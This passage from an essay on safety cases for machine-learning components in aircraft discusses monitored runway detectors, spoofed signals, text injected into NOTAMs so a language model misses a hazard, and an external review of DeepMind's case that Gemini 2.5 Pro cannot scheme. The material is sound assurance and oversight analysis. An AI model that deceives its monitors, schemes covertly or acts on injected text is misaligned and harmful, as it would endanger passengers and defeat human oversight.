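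6. Somebody checks throughout service that these conditions still hold.

If all six are true, an attacker who controls the component completely cannot cause a hazard more often than the containment fails by itself. In symbols:

P(hazard | attack) ≤ P(containment fails | attack) = P(containment fails)

The inequality holds because working containment stops every output that could cause a hazard. The equality holds only if an attack on the component does not make the containment more likely to fail. The formula does not include the network's error rate.

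Assuming that the component can produce any output requires no evidence about the network, but it does require a complete description of the interface. The description must cover silence, late answers and sequences of outputs that mislead gradually. The most serious defeater is an influence that the description leaves out, such as the component using up a shared processor's time. Engineers can address this with partitioning and an assured gate that passes on only a fixed set of values, in a fixed format, at a fixed rate.

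To check every path from the component, the applicant can trace each output to all the equipment that uses it, inspect the wiring, and feed false outputs into the real system. It is harder to trace how people use an output. Suppose the detector's outline of the runway also appears on a cockpit screen. If the monitor rejects the outline, the autopilot disconnects, but a pilot flying by hand in haze may steer by the outline still on the screen. The display should therefore show only what the monitor has accepted and go blank after a rejection. Any new use of the output should reopen the safety case.

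The usual evidence for the containment is the work done to meet the required software level, together with an analysis of hardware failures. That work may miss a rare programming error. Suppose one detector output in 10¹² triggers such an error in the monitor. A fleet that makes 5,000 landings a day, with 3,600 outputs per approach, would trigger it by chance about once in 150 years. But an attacker who has bought the equipment can search for that output in private, then look for a pattern that makes the network produce it.

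The best approach is to keep the monitor simple enough for engineers to prove that it handles every output correctly, which they cannot do if it is a large neural network. Bloomfield and Rushby would allow an AI guard where perception requires one, as long as it differs from the component it checks. That may be reasonable protection against ordinary mistakes, but it leaves the guard with the same kind of weakness to an attacker as the component.

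**The truth of the inputs.** A monitor must read the component's output to judge it, but the facts it checks that output against must come from another source. An applicant can show this with a trace of the monitor's inputs. The obvious defeater is an attacker who deceives the component and the monitor at once, for example by painting a field and forging satellite signals. An applicant cannot prove that nobody will manage both, but it can choose sources that an attacker would have to reach by different means, and it can switch the detector off when one of them becomes doubtful.

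What remains is a judgement about difficulty, which the applicant should record as a residual doubt with an expiry date.

Flight simulations and fuel calculations can show that the fallback, abandoning the approach, is harmless for one aircraft, but an attacker may trigger it for many. Suppose an airport can land 40 aircraft an hour and 30 of those due in the next hour carry the detector. If an attacker's pattern makes all 30 go around, the airport has up to 70 aircraft to land in the following hour. If later crews have another way to land, the applicant can reply that controllers will tell them to leave the detector off once the first few crews have reported rejections. If they have no other way to land, the approval should exclude the airport. Training the network against known attacks is worthwhile because it may reduce the number of abandoned approaches, but the applicant cannot rely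 on any particular reduction.

**Checks in service.** According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), assessors should state which changes or observations require them to restrict or reassess a system. One defeater is that a monitoring team may notice nothing until an attack has succeeded. Before any attack, though, a mechanic can inject a false position every month to confirm that the monitor still rejects it, and an auditor can check that no other equipment has started to use the detector's output. The remaining conditions have to protect the aircraft during the first attack.

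### The argument for the runway detector

For Example A, the top claim could be that an attacker who controls the detector on every approach cannot make the aeroplane leave the runway more than once in a billion flight hours. The stated context is that the attacker can arrange anything on the ground and own a copy of the detector, but cannot touch the aircraft.

Two independent monitors each need a position accurate to about three metres. One can use satellite navigation. The other cannot rely on an inertial system alone, because a typical airliner's inertial position drifts by about a nautical mile an hour, or half a metre a second, and would be off by three metres in about six seconds. It could use the beams of an instrument landing system (ILS), but international standards require accuracy of about three metres at the start of the runway only for the best grade of ILS. The context therefore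 has to limit the detector to runways with that grade.

| Claim | Main evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The detector can send only the runway marks, ten times a second | Design of the gate; tests with late, missing and malformed outputs | A fault in the gate |
| Only the monitored autopilot path uses the marks | Wiring trace; inspection of the cockpit displays | A later modification adds another user |
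| Two level A sets of monitor and fallback keep the aircraft within its limits | Proof of the switching rule; simulated approaches; hardware failure rates | Damage weakens the fallback |
| One monitor uses satellites and the other uses ILS, and neither uses the camera | Trace of all inputs and corrections | Somebody forges both signals and paints the ground |
| An abandoned approach is no worse than a nuisance | Fuel plans; simulations with many aircraft | Fog closes every alternative at once |
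| The airline would notice if any of this changed | Monthly injection tests; records of disagreement; audits | Staff skip the checks |

The ILS also fixes a weakness in the earlier design, whose monitor could not reliably detect an aircraft 21 metres too low. A second ILS beam marks the correct descent path, so the monitor can measure height errors directly.

The applicant must not combine all its evidence into a single total. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against pooling evidence that shares a common cause of failure or applies under different conditions, so millions of ordinary approaches should not count towards the claim about attacks.

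The applicant also has to show that landings just inside the monitor's 8.25-metre threshold are acceptable, even if an attacker causes them all day.

### The weakest premise for the notice reader

In Example B, the restrictions on the model make much of the argument easier to support. The weak premise concerns the truth of the inputs.

Suppose a notice mentions only in its free text that part of a runway is unusable, and an attacker has added wording that makes the model miss this. Any check on the model's reading, including the word search, has to use the same notice, so a second language model would also receive the added wording and might fail in the same way. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that checking the output of language models will often require more AI, although conventional software can check some tasks.

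The applicant therefore needs a source of information outside the notice. Before landing, a controller who can see the runway may tell the crew that it has been shortened. This warning is a barrier, but it comes late in the flight, and the applicant would have to show that controllers reliably mention such hazards.

If it cannot show this, its top claim has to be weaker. The claim could be that the model cannot hide a coded restriction, and that a missed free-text hazard has at most a minor or major effect. The second part would need evidence from the simulator sessions described earlier, in which the reader omits a hazard. If the crews choose the shortened runway and cannot stop in time, the case fails for that use.

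### Confirmation bias and missing figures

A safety case can look complete because the people who wrote it never thought of the path that leads to the accident. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield et al., 2026) reports a test of how much an outside review could find. Google DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. One step in the argument was that a model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to cause such harm.

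The reviewers looked for severe harm that had required no stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. In both cases one change passed through ordinary controls. These cases undermine the claim that ordinary oversight prevents severe harm, although they were accidents and so do not show that a scheming model would succeed.

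The review took six people about four person-months. One of them, Bloomfield, helped create Assurance 2.0, the method they used, so the exercise is better evidence for outside review than for that method. The reviewers were also unsure whether DeepMind had used the case for a real decision or only as research.

The six-premise argument is open to the same bias. Before spoofing became common, an engineer could have written in good faith that an aircraft's ground beacons were independent of satellite navigation. Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers analyse the risks themselves before reading the developer's analysis, and that they write counter-cases arguing that the system is unsafe. For Example A, a separate team could assume that the aircraft has veered off the runway and work backwards, looking for ways each premise could be false.

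A further criticism is that DeepMind's case did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to supply a definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident. DeepMind listed several defeaters of its own argument, but it neither estimated the remaining risk nor explained why that risk was acceptable. Feakins and colleagues find that most analysis in safety cases for the most advanced AI models is qualitative. They argue that a named risk owner should explicitly decide whether to accept the remaining risk, and they warn against "paper safety", in which a safety case is used merely to rubber-stamp a decision.

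Aviation's limit for catastrophic conditions provides the missing target. The applicant for Example A can also give a rate for random containment failures, about 10⁻¹⁰ per hour for the two independent sets described earlier.

The safety case should describe the attack in which somebody forges two signals and paints a field, rate its difficulty, date the rating and name the person who accepted the risk. Adding a probability for this attack would be misleading, because nobody can estimate it. This leaves the case without a single number for the whole risk, but such a number would hide the part that depends on judgement.

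### Why install a component that nothing depends on?

An airline may have reason to buy a detector even if the aircraft has to be safe whatever the detector does, because a component can provide a large benefit without earning safety credit. The fast program in Sha's sorting example does this. A benefit is anything useful that the component does. Safety credit is a reduction in what the applicant must prove about the rest of the aircraft because the component is expected to work.

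The notice reader could also be useful without earning credit. In an invented example, crews without it miss 2% of the hazards that appear only in free text. Crews with it miss 60% of the hazards an attacker has hidden from the model and 0.5% of the rest. If attackers hide one hazard in 10,000, crews with the reader miss about 51 in every 10,000 instead of 200, which is a good reason for an airline to buy it. But a crew that an attacker has targeted is 30 times as likely to miss the hazard as it would be without the reader, and the safety assessment has to deal with that case.

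The benefit shrinks when checking is almost as hard as the job itself. The design for Example A needs the best grade of ILS, and runways that have one can generally support automatic landings already. The detector may guide the aircraft a few metres closer to the centreline, which may not justify the cost of two monitors. It would be far more valuable at a runway without such equipment, but the applicant cannot complete the safety argument there. A less critical use, such as warning the crew that the aircraft seems to be lined up with a taxiway, needs much less containment and might be the better product.

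A benefit can also turn into credit without anyone deciding that it should. If the detector works well for ten years, an airport may close its ILS, airlines may carry less fuel for a second attempt, and pilots may lose practice in landing without it. The fallback would then no longer be safe, even though nobody had changed the detector or its monitors. The approval should therefore name the ground equipment, fuel and pilot training that the fallback needs, and it should lapse if any of them disappears. Barrett and colleagues describe a similar drift at AI developers, where over-reliance on AI could weaken the safeguards against a later model.
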